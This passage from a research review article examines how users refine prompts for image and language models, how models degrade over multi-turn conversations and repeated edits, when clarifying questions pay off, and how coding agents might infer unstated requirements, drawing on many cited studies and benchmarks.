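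Users can keep whichever of their five pictures is best. On the DreamSim similarity score, each person's best attempt beat their first by 23% on average. Some of that gain is luck, because the best of five pictures will usually beat the first even if the person learns nothing.

To estimate how much of the improvement was luck, the researchers had a language model write variations of each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures. With as many rewrites as the person had, the model's best attempt achieved 52% of the human improvement. With 20 rewrites, it achieved 87%. Chance alone would produce roughly this growth. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 independent draws is about 1.6 times as far above the average as the best of five, and 87 is about 1.7 times 52.

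So people could have made about half of their progress by trying random variations and keeping the best one. The other half came from something the blind rewriter lacked, which could be what people learned from the pictures or just the ability to see the target.

### How people adapt to a better model

A larger experiment by Jahani, Manning and colleagues, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, suggests that revision is more valuable. In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce one of 15 target images. Each person wrote at least ten prompts for DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, without knowing which one they were using.

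People using DALL-E 3 got closer to their targets than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the newer model's advantage. The other 49% appeared only with prompts that people wrote while using DALL-E 3. Those prompts were 24% longer on average and more often built on the person's previous attempt. On DALL-E 2, they did no better than DALL-E 2 users' own prompts, so the extra detail helped only with a model that could follow it.

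The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Vafa and colleagues | Jahani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An image from the same model | A picture from a free image library |
| Attempts | Five | At least ten in up to 25 minutes |
| Pay | $12.50 to $13.50 an hour | $4, plus $8 for the top 20% of participants |
| Score | Human ratings and DreamSim | Similarity according to CLIP, a neural network that compares images, averaged over ten pictures per prompt |
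| Comparison | Each person's later attempts with their first | Users of a newer model with users of an older one |

The results are easier to reconcile than they look because the 49% is a share of a small gap. DALL-E 3's total advantage was about 0.19 standard deviations, so adaptation accounts for about 0.09. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random prompt from a DALL-E 3 user would score higher than a random prompt from a DALL-E 2 user only about 53% of the time when both run on DALL-E 3. The figure would be somewhat higher for a single target, since some of the spread in scores comes from differences in difficulty between targets. An average over thousands of prompts can reveal a gain of that size, but a parent comparing one poster with the next could easily miss it. The bonus and the extra attempts may also have led people to revise more carefully than they did in the smaller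 study.

### When a program rewrites the prompt

In the third group of the DALL-E experiment, GPT-4 rewrote every prompt before the image model received it. OpenAI's API for DALL-E 3 did this by default, and participants couldn't see it happening. The rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58% (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

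Rewriting had the opposite effect in *GenOlympiad*, the test of deliberately difficult images, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. The scores for each type of task help explain why. One prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. A language model can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives will do, so the image model only has to draw them. On tasks with a hidden calculation like this one, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, and on tasks about rendering text it rose from 30.4 to 62.2. On spatial and 3D tasks it fell from 18.4 to 12.5, although a score that gives partial credit hardly changed. A different rewriting program, PromptEnhancer-32B, raised the overall strict score only to 15.1.

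In that test, the prompt contained the whole goal, so a capable enough rewriter could make its implications explicit. The DALL-E participants had a target in front of them that GPT-4 couldn't see, so any detail it added was a guess. Similarly, if a parent types "girl playing the cello, yellow lamp" and the rewriter adds an audience, that addition is a guess about what the parent wants.

Vafa and colleagues' blind rewriter also had to guess, but its rewrites helped. The difference is that a program with access to the target then picked the best picture, whereas the DALL-E experiment averaged the scores of all the pictures. Guesses are useful if somebody who knows the goal can choose among them, so a tool that rewrites prompts could show the user pictures from several rewrites. It could at least show the new wording so that the user can delete unwanted additions, such as the audience.

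### Requirements that arrive one at a time

In a conversation, users can start with a rough request and add details as they think of them, but language models handle this surprisingly badly.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including code, database queries and arithmetic. A small language model simulated a user who had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

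Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. Models that received all the pieces together as a list kept 95% of their original score, so the splitting itself did not cause the drop. Spreading the pieces over just two messages was enough to lower scores. Scores did not fall on translation, which was tested separately, probably because a model can translate each new batch of sentences without redoing the earlier ones.

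The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. Ability, measured by the 90th percentile of the scores, fell by only 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did on a given run was largely luck. Setting the temperature to zero left a gap of about 30 points.

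Laban and colleagues identify several causes. Models tend to propose a full answer before they have all the facts and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then rely too much on that answer when new facts arrive. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies add further assumptions.

The simulated user only supplied the next fact and never explained what was wrong with an answer. A real user who says "you forgot that the snowballs melt" might get better results. But real users also forget requirements and give up, and for reasons like these Laban and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in practice. The study's tasks also had fairly clear right answers, so the 39% may not apply to writing a toast or a short story.

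Newer models' scores drop less, but they still drop. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models. Scores fell by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a model that does well on single prompts isn't necessarily the safest choice for a long conversation. Letting models retrieve documents doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares several retrieval methods, and all of them did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces.

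Li and colleagues also tested how much the models' own earlier replies contributed to their failures. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 51% of the failures but made 15% of the successes fail. Regenerating the answer with the replies left in would also have fixed some failures, but in a small check on one model, removing the replies helped much more.

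The effect depended on the task. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points when the model had to call software tools, and lowered them by 13 points when it had to write code, perhaps because a draft program contains work worth keeping. The researchers also removed replies one at a time from 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one of the removals improved the result. But the harmful replies followed no simple pattern, such as being the most recent, so a user would have trouble guessing which to delete.

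Training may eventually remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way for models to teach themselves to handle requirements that arrive in pieces. The method recovered 75 to 100% of the lost performance on arithmetic problems, but the smallest model then performed worse on single prompts.

### Drift in repeated edits

Editing a picture in place should keep the parts the user likes, but many editing models regenerate the whole picture each time. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) repeatedly told models to "make everything unchanged", and the pictures changed anyway. They attribute this to training on clean images, because from the second edit onward a model has to work on its own output, which already contains small errors.

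Their benchmark consists of 100 sessions of ten edits each. GPT-4o judged whether each edit followed the instruction and otherwise stayed consistent with the previous picture. GPT-Image-1, from 2025, got all ten edits right in 1% of sessions. GPT-Image-2 did so in 96% and Nano Banana Pro in 91%, while three open models did so in 3% to 15%. The open models' errors built up over a session. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 got the first three edits right in 98% of sessions. At that rate, it would have got all ten right in about 93% of sessions, but it did so in only 3%.

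The 96% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a picture can stay close to the previous one at every step and still end up far from the original. In *MTEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model compare each picture with the original over eight edits and score its consistency from 0 to 10. Between the first edit and the eighth, the average fell from 9.79 to 7.51 for Nano Banana Pro and from 8.72 to 5.81 for GPT Image 2. These averages reflect failed edits as well as gradual drift, since a sequence scores zero on every turn after a failed one. GPT Image 2's score for visual quality fell only from 4.22 to 4.17 out of 5 over the same edits. A parent who only checks that the poster still looks good could miss that the girl has a different face.

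Even a single edit can alter parts of an image that the user didn't ask to change. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured these unrequested changes in 1,053 edits made with Qwen-Image-Edit. The typical error outside the area each edit concerned was about a quarter of the full brightness range, but only about 8% in a sample of edits at the resolution that suits the model best. Pasting only the edited area back into the original keeps everything else identical, provided the tool marks the right area.

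Drift is hardest to judge after a change to the whole picture, such as a new style. *ACEdit* (2026) points out that no part of the image has to stay the same after such an edit, so comparing the result with the original can't separate unwanted changes from requested ones.

Text documents also deteriorate when models edit them repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on edits that can be exactly reversed. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back. A perfect editor would return the original ledger. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning it intact. Basic tools for editing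 files and running code didn't help the four models tested with them.

Each of those edits reorganised a whole document, so someone who asks for one new sentence at a time should lose less. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But every edit took place in a fresh session with no earlier conversation to confuse the model, so the damage was in the document itself and starting a new conversation would not repair it.

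### When to start again

Laban and colleagues recommend that when a conversation goes wrong, users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take that summary to a new conversation. Their results support starting a new conversation over repeating the requirements in the old one. On four of their tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the requirements arrived in pieces. Restating them all at the end of the same conversation raised the score to 76.6, and giving the full list in a new conversation raised it to 90.9.

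The user should read the summary before reusing it, because the model may have listed some of its own guesses as requirements. The summary should also include any decisions the user made along the way. If the parent saw the blue light in an early poster and decided to keep it, a new conversation will have no record of that decision unless the summary mentions it.

Restarting makes most sense when a new requirement contradicts something the model assumed early on, or when the model keeps returning to an answer the user has rejected. It makes less sense when the current draft contains good work that would be hard to describe. In that case, the user can take the draft into the new conversation along with the list. If the document is long, the user may want to compare the draft with an earlier version first, in case content has been lost.

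Whether to rewrite the prompt or edit the picture depends on how much of the picture is already right. If the composition is wrong, rewriting the prompt loses little worth keeping. If only the girl's age is wrong, an edit is better. When several details need changing, the parent can reduce drift by going back to the earliest good version and asking for all the changes at once, instead of repeatedly editing the latest picture. However, models tend to miss more requirements as a request gets longer. If the model misses one of the changes, the parent can try again from the same early version so that errors from the failed attempt don't carry over.

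## Asking the user questions before answering

A model can ask the user about gaps in a request instead of filling them with assumptions. Before drawing anything, it could ask the parent a *clarifying question*, such as where the girl should sit. But questions take the user's time, and many aren't worth that time.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the model's best guess about a detail is wrong with probability $p$, and a wrong guess costs the user $L$ minutes of rework. A question costs $c$ minutes and settles the matter. Guessing costs $pL$ minutes on average, so the model should ask when

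$$pL > c$$

If the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and a mistake wastes ten minutes, guessing wastes three minutes on average, so asking a one-minute question saves two minutes. If the chance is only 5%, guessing wastes half a minute on average, and asking takes half a minute longer than that. Asking and guessing break even at 10%.

The time a mistake would waste matters as much as the chance of making one. If a model can redraw a parent's poster in 30 seconds, a guess that is wrong 60% of the time wastes only 18 seconds on average, so the model should draw the poster without asking. A coding agent whose mistake would waste an hour should ask a one-minute question even if the chance of a mistake is only 2%.

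A question may fail to help because the user doesn't know the answer or the model doesn't use it properly. If a question works with probability $a$, the condition for asking it becomes $apL > c$. In the 30% case, a question that works half the time saves 1.5 minutes on average and takes one minute. A question that works only 30% of the time saves 0.9 minutes on average, so it isn't worth asking.

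Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which clarifying questions help in software engineering. They removed information from real bug reports, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. GPT-5 then wrote questions about the incomplete reports, and the researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer. The answer to a question like "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" may be useful, but the person who reported the bug probably can't provide it.

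The researchers trained a small model to ask questions that were both relevant and answerable. The agent solved about 37% of the tasks with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Extra questions often made no difference or lowered the success rate, because useless answers gave the agent more irrelevant text to read. GPT-5 also simulated the user in this experiment and had access to the full report, so real users might have answered fewer of the questions.

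A model can also state its assumption and carry on. Suppose the parent needs five seconds to read "I've assumed A4 portrait", and catching a mistake then means losing five minutes instead of ten. If the chance of a mistake is 5%, the note saves 15 seconds on average, which is more than the time it takes to read, so it is worth including where a question would not be worth asking.

In practice, the model has to estimate all these numbers. It can easily underestimate $L$, which includes the harm from mistakes that the user never notices. $c$ includes the interruption, the time to answer, and perhaps less careful checking of the result.

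### Choosing what to ask

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built agents that question the user before generating an image. Each agent keeps a *belief graph*, which lists the things that might appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. A language model writes the graph from the prompt, including things the prompt mentions, unmentioned things that may well appear, and background matters such as style and time of day.

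For each uncertain item, the graph has the possible values with their probabilities, and an importance score between 0 and 1. The agent measures its uncertainty by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. One of the agents multiplies entropy by importance and asks about the item with the highest score. With invented numbers, its graph for the concert poster might include these items:

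| Detail | Agent's belief | Entropy (bits) | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl's position | centre 70%, left 20%, right 10% | 1.16 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Light | blue 60%, white 25%, yellow 15% | 1.35 | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| Curtain colour | four colours, 25% each | 2.00 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Whether there is a cello | yes 99%, no 1% | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

The agent is least certain about the curtains, but they hardly matter, so it asks about the girl's position instead. It offers the likely answers as choices: centre, left, right or something else. The parent picks left. The agent adds "at the left" to the prompt and builds a new graph from the result. With the position settled, the light has the highest score, so the agent asks about that next. After the last question, it sends the finished prompt to an image model. The parent can also edit the graph directly.

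The method depends on the language model listing the right items. If the graph has no entry for an empty corner, the agent will never ask about it. The importance scores are also the agent's own estimates, and they don't account for differences in what people care about.

These weaknesses showed up when Hahn and colleagues compared the scoring-rule agent with two others. In one, a language model read the graph and wrote the question itself. In the other, the language model had only the conversation and a set of principles, such as avoiding redundancy and making questions easy to answer. The agent without the graph did best on almost every automatic measure. On a set of 30 artistic scenes, pictures made from the original short prompts scored 0.353 out of 1 for matching a full description of the target. After 15 rounds of questions, the scoring-rule agent reached 0.685 and the agent without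 the graph reached 0.955. The scoring-rule agent sometimes asked redundant questions, such as whether there was a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one.

People then ranked four pictures for each target, one from the short prompt and one from each of the three agents. Hahn and colleagues report that an agent's picture came first in more than 80% of cases, but random ranking would have given 75% because three of the four pictures came from agents. On content, the short prompt's picture came first 18%, 22% and 13% of the time on the three sets of images, compared with 25% by chance. The agents had a clearer advantage on style, where the short prompt's picture came first only 3% to 16% of the time.

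A program answered the agents' questions in these tests. In a separate survey of 143 people who regularly use image generators, 91% thought clarifying questions could help them, though about a third of those chose only the weaker option, "could help". They were judging the idea of the feature rather than the experience of answering 15 questions.

A question can reduce uncertainty about the user without helping the agent decide what to do, so reducing uncertainty is also not quite the right aim. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline can affect the choice, but asking which airline the user prefers can't, even though the answer may reveal a lot about the user.

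They measure the value of a question as the difference it makes to the final result:

$$\text{value of asking} = \text{expected result if the agent asks} - \text{expected result if it proceeds}$$

During training, the system runs the same task several times from the same point, sometimes asking the question first and sometimes letting the agent continue without asking. A small controller learns to predict how much asking will improve the result, and it asks only when it predicts an improvement. Asking can make the result worse if the agent misuses the answer. The benefit of asking also shrinks as the agent gets better at guessing and grows as it gets better at using answers, so the system trains the controller and the agent together.

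On a small model, Qwen3-4B, this approach had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tested. On a travel-planning task, it beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points. However, it needs a program that can score the final result, and a flight booking is much easier to score this way than a poster.

### How often models ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that often have more than one reading. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of the story. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when the models simply had to answer, they asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages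 made them ask even less often.

The models' ability to recognise ambiguity is less certain than the 60% to 80% suggests, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that called everything ambiguous would have scored 100% on the ambiguous questions. The task also asked for an answer, which may have discouraged the models from asking clarifying questions. The models were fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

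The companies that make these models want them to handle ambiguity sensibly. An early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on using conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in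 philosophy and practice.

Anthropic takes a similar approach. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and warn that the model's behaviour may not always match the document. Under both companies' guidance, whether to ask therefore depends heavily on the model's judgement.

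### Asking too little or too much

Newer models don't seem to judge well when to ask questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a November 2026 Microsoft study by Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, found that even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to answer ambiguous questions straight away unless told otherwise.

The simulated user in this study was a program with a hidden list of preferences. For a request about senior employees, the list might specify that "senior" refers to age rather than job title or joining date, and give the age at which seniority begins. If the model asked about a preference on the list, the program stated it. If the model gave an answer that violated a preference, the program corrected it. If the model asked about anything else, the program replied "Please proceed with your best judgment".

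For each conversation, Dutta and colleagues counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. A conversation with none of these was clean. They tested GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA with no instruction about ambiguity, with an instruction to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, and with a longer set of tuned instructions on when and how to ask:

| Per conversation | No instruction | Told to clarify | Tuned instructions |
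|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (early ones count less) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Length in turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Share that were clean | 31.84% | 24.61% | 39.49% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions reduced wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but the model then kept asking about things the user had already settled. In one pattern, the user explained that "why" referred to capability rather than motivation, and the model then divided capability into finer and finer variants. Sometimes the model asked for confirmation even though it had already worked out what the user meant.

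The tuned instructions came from reviewing 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. They raised GPT-5.4's share of clean conversations from 32% to 39%, so most conversations still had at least one problem. The test had 3,649 conversations based on 1,142 questions, with one conversation for each possible meaning of a question. A model that always answered the same meaning of a question would be right in one conversation per question, or about 31% of the total. GPT-5.4 without instructions therefore had about as many clean conversations as a model that never adapted its first answer to the user.

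Letting a model ask questions freely works better when there are fewer things to ask about. When the task was to draw charts from tables, instructing the model to clarify raised the share of clean conversations from 20% to 30%, and GPT-5.4 repeated itself in very few of them. A table limits what a chart can show, while a question about the world can have many more sensible interpretations.

Counting mistakes doesn't tell us whether a model asked enough to justify the trouble. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, combine both sides in a single score. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives a conversation the reward

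$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model ends up with the user's intended meaning and 0 if not, $C$ is the cost of the text the model writes, and $P$ is a penalty for unhelpful behaviour such as redundant questions. *Regret* is the difference between the reward of a reference strategy, which plans its questions using the benchmark's list of possible meanings, and the reward of the model.

To compare easy and hard cases, the benchmark divides regret by the amount that good questions could have added to the score. Suppose answering immediately scores 0.40, the reference strategy scores 0.95 and the model scores 0.65. The regret is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30 and the possible gain is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so the normalised regret is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 0.55. Normalised regret is 0 for a model that matches the reference strategy and 1 for a model that does only as well as answering immediately.

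Models that reach the right meaning almost equally often can differ greatly in how efficiently they do it. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 79.3% and 79.5% of conversations, but their normalised regret was 0.58 and 0.97. Llama took almost twice as many turns and incurred more penalties, so overall it did barely better than answering immediately. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a normalised regret of 0.56.

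These rankings depend on the benchmark's scoring, which penalizes the model's words but not the user's time. A short question that sends the parent to look for a printer's specifications therefore adds almost no penalty. Ta and colleagues accept that other uses may need a different balance, such as those where mistakes are serious enough to justify extra confirmation.

### Rewarding whole conversations

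The usual way of training chat models does little to reward asking questions. Raters or a reward model typically judge one reply at a time. If a user asks for a toast for Taylor, a finished toast looks more helpful than "What is the occasion?", even if the model wrote a wedding toast and Taylor is retiring. The benefit of the question appears only later in the conversation, after the reward has been given. Su and Cardie suggest this is why models notice ambiguity but don't mention it, though their experiments didn't test the explanation.

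*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, proposes rewarding each reply for the conversation it is likely to lead to. If $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t_{j+1:K}$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal, the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^*(t_{1:j},\, t_{j+1:K} \mid g)\right]$$

Here $R^*$ scores the whole conversation, and the average is over possible continuations. This average is estimated by having a simulated user continue the conversation several times from each candidate reply. Suppose the conversations score 5, 6 and 7 when the reply is a finished toast, and 7, 8 and 9 when it is a question. The averages are 6 and 8, so training favours the question, even though raters would have preferred the toast if they had compared only the two replies.

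The quality of this reward depends on how realistic the simulated user is. If the simulated user always knows the answer, the model learns that asking works and may keep asking people who have no answer.

### When the user has no answer yet

A parent with no drawing style in mind can't answer "What style would you like?" In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that most research on clarification overlooks this problem because it assumes the user has a complete goal and just hasn't stated it. They trained models with a simulated user whose goal is incomplete at the start.

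The simulated parent's preferences form a tree, from general to specific. For drawing style, a branch might run from "looks handmade" to "ink drawing" to "thin ink lines with a grey wash". At first, the simulated parent knows only that the poster should look handmade and can't request anything more specific. If the model asks "What kind of handmade?", the simulated parent gives a vague answer and discovers nothing. If the model shows an ink drawing or asks whether the parent would like one, the simulated parent discovers that preference and can state it from then on. It can then discover the next level of the branch. Enough options that are close but wrong can also make a preference start to emerge.

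The reward for a reply is the number of preferences it helps the user discover, minus a penalty for length:

$$R = \left(|I_{t+1}| - |I_t|\right) - \min\left(\lambda \max(0,\, n - \tau),\, 1\right)$$

$I_t$ is the set of preferences the user has discovered by turn $t$, $n$ is the length of the reply in tokens, $\tau$ is the length at which the penalty starts, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the penalty grows. A reply that reveals two preferences and has a length penalty of 0.3 earns 1.7. A short question that the user can't answer earns nothing. Since the penalty can't exceed 1, a long reply never loses more than it would earn by revealing one preference.

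In the simulations, concrete options worked better than open questions. Kim and colleagues gave two untrained models the same instructions to help users discover what they wanted. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score fell on all three tasks, including from 45.6 to 40.0 in drawing. *CollabLLM*'s model, which also relies mainly on questions, scored slightly below the untrained Llama on all three.

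Training further raised Qwen's creative writing score, to 45.2, and shortened the conversations by about a third. The best version alternated between offering several options and developing one of them. A version that mostly offered options scored only 34.9, probably because some preferences become clear only once a draft exists. Training did not improve Llama's score in technical writing because, according to Kim and colleagues, the trained model varied features that such articles normally share.

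Questions do badly in the simulations partly because of the simulator's rules. Simulated users can't name a preference they haven't discovered, so they always fail to answer an open question about it. Real people can sometimes work out an answer when asked, so questions probably work better with them than with simulated users.

The study with people is therefore more informative. Kim and colleagues asked 75 participants to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. Of those using the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the one with instructions. These percentages are consistent with groups of 25, so the difference between the trained and ordinary models would be one person. The case for the trained model is somewhat stronger because its users were also more satisfied with the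 final text, took less time, and reached high satisfaction earlier in the conversation.

Participants said the ordinary model followed commands but kept making minor changes to the same text. The model given instructions offered options that gave people ideas, but some felt it wasted time before starting to write. Some users of the trained model said it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or too standardised.

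### How far to trust simulated users

Most of the evidence on clarifying questions comes from tests in which a program plays the user, and the choice of program can change the results. Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with a conventional simulated user, a language model instructed to act like a person. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 63% when GPT-5 played the user and 45% when the smaller model Phi-4 did. With their own simulated user, which can reveal only the preferences on its list, accuracy was 62% with either model playing the user.

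A conventional simulated user can also make the tested model look better than it is. Dutta and colleagues found that their conventional version sometimes volunteered hints, solved part of the task, or ended the conversation while the answer was still wrong. Their restricted version did less of this, but it is more consistent rather than more realistic. Real users may be unsure what they want, misunderstand questions or get bored, and the restricted version reproduces none of this. Dutta and colleagues say they did not aim to imitate real people.

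Some benchmarks try to include difficult users. When RegretBench's simulated user gave contradictory replies instead of cooperative ones, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed more than twice as many turns, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick also needed more turns, but its success rate hardly changed. A model that does well with a cooperative user may therefore not be the best choice for an indecisive one.

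Researchers can also check a simulator's assumptions against real conversations. DiscoverLLM assumes that preferences become more specific but never reverse. Kim and colleagues found a real reversal in only 4 of 75 conversations with people, which supports the assumption for short writing tasks, where sessions averaged about 15 minutes. The assumption is less likely to hold for longer projects, such as the two-and-a-half-hour train design sessions, where one designer took on a different problem halfway through.

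Simulated users are most useful for finding faults that don't depend on how people feel or what they know, such as a model asking the same question twice. They are much weaker evidence of whether people can answer a question or mind being asked, and the decision to ask depends on both. Because they reply instantly, they also can't show how long a question would take a real person to answer.

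## Inferring unstated requirements from files, records and history

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes requirements that the user doesn't know about. In its example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, so the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The agent adds it, and the shop starts charging customers twice. The request logs already showed that most timed-out payments had gone through and only the reply had been lost.

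The owner couldn't have written a better prompt without knowing what was in the logs. A question might not have helped either. If the agent had asked what happens to a payment that times out, the owner would probably have said that it fails. The owner could easily have confirmed that customers should pay once per order, but the agent had to read the logs before it could suspect double charging and ask about it.

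### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements. *Stated requirements* are what the user asks for, based on an understanding of the task that may be incomplete or wrong. *True requirements* are what the finished work must satisfy, whether or not anyone knows them yet. *Inferred requirements* are the agent's estimate of the true ones, which starts from the instruction and can change as the agent reads files and runs experiments.

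Let $r_i(x)$ be 1 if the project in state $x$ satisfies true requirement $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is

$$U(x) = \prod_i r_i(x)$$

so one unmet requirement makes the whole outcome 0. A module that retries payments correctly but charges customers twice scores 1 × 0 = 0.

An agent can learn of a missing requirement by two routes. On the *user-mediated route*, the agent delivers work that violates the requirement, and the user sees the consequence and asks for a fix in the next instruction. On the *agent-driven route*, the agent finds the requirement by checking the code or records, or by running an experiment, before it delivers anything. Liu and colleagues use *outcome alignment* to mean the ability to satisfy the true requirements while the instruction is still incomplete.

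Most tests of incomplete instructions give the missing requirements to a simulated user, whom the agent can ask. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 480 software projects, and asking questions recovered only part of what the agents lost by not having the complete specification. The main difficulty was keeping track of the answers and turning them into a working program. In the payment case, the user cannot supply the missing requirement, so the agent must also find it by itself.

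An agent can infer unstated requirements only where evidence of them exists. The concert poster's design must allow for the printer trimming the edges, and an agent could find that requirement in the printer's instructions. But no file contains the right drawing style if the parent hasn't formed a preference.

### How often the project contains the answer

To see how common such gaps are, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations with coding agents. The sessions averaged 17 user messages. Human annotators judged that 56% of the first instructions left out something important that later proved necessary. In those sessions, they examined each later message that added or changed a requirement and judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of these requirements before the user stated them.

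An agent could not necessarily have met half of the missing requirements on its first attempt, because the evidence that annotators considered included errors and results from the agent's earlier work in the session. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, which can make a requirement look easier to predict. The other 48% of the requirements had to come from the user.

### Testing whether agents find what is there

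Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine learning experiments. Each task has five true requirements, all of which the agent can discover from the project. The user's first message covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The message may also suggest a mistaken solution.

The agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, a simulated user describes one visible consequence of the most important unmet requirement, without stating the rule behind it. For comparison, the agent also attempts each task once with a complete instruction.

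These are the shares of tasks on which four of the models met all five requirements:

| Model | Complete instruction | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, after up to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

Across all eight frontier models, the success rate on the first submission was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. All-or-nothing scoring makes this drop look larger than scoring each requirement separately would. Kimi-K3 still met 69% of the individual requirements, compared with 92% under the complete instruction. But a model that meets each of five independent requirements 69% of the time will meet all five only about 15% of the time, and meeting the other four does little to make up for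 a serious failure, such as a shop charging customers twice.

### What prompting, feedback and planning recovered

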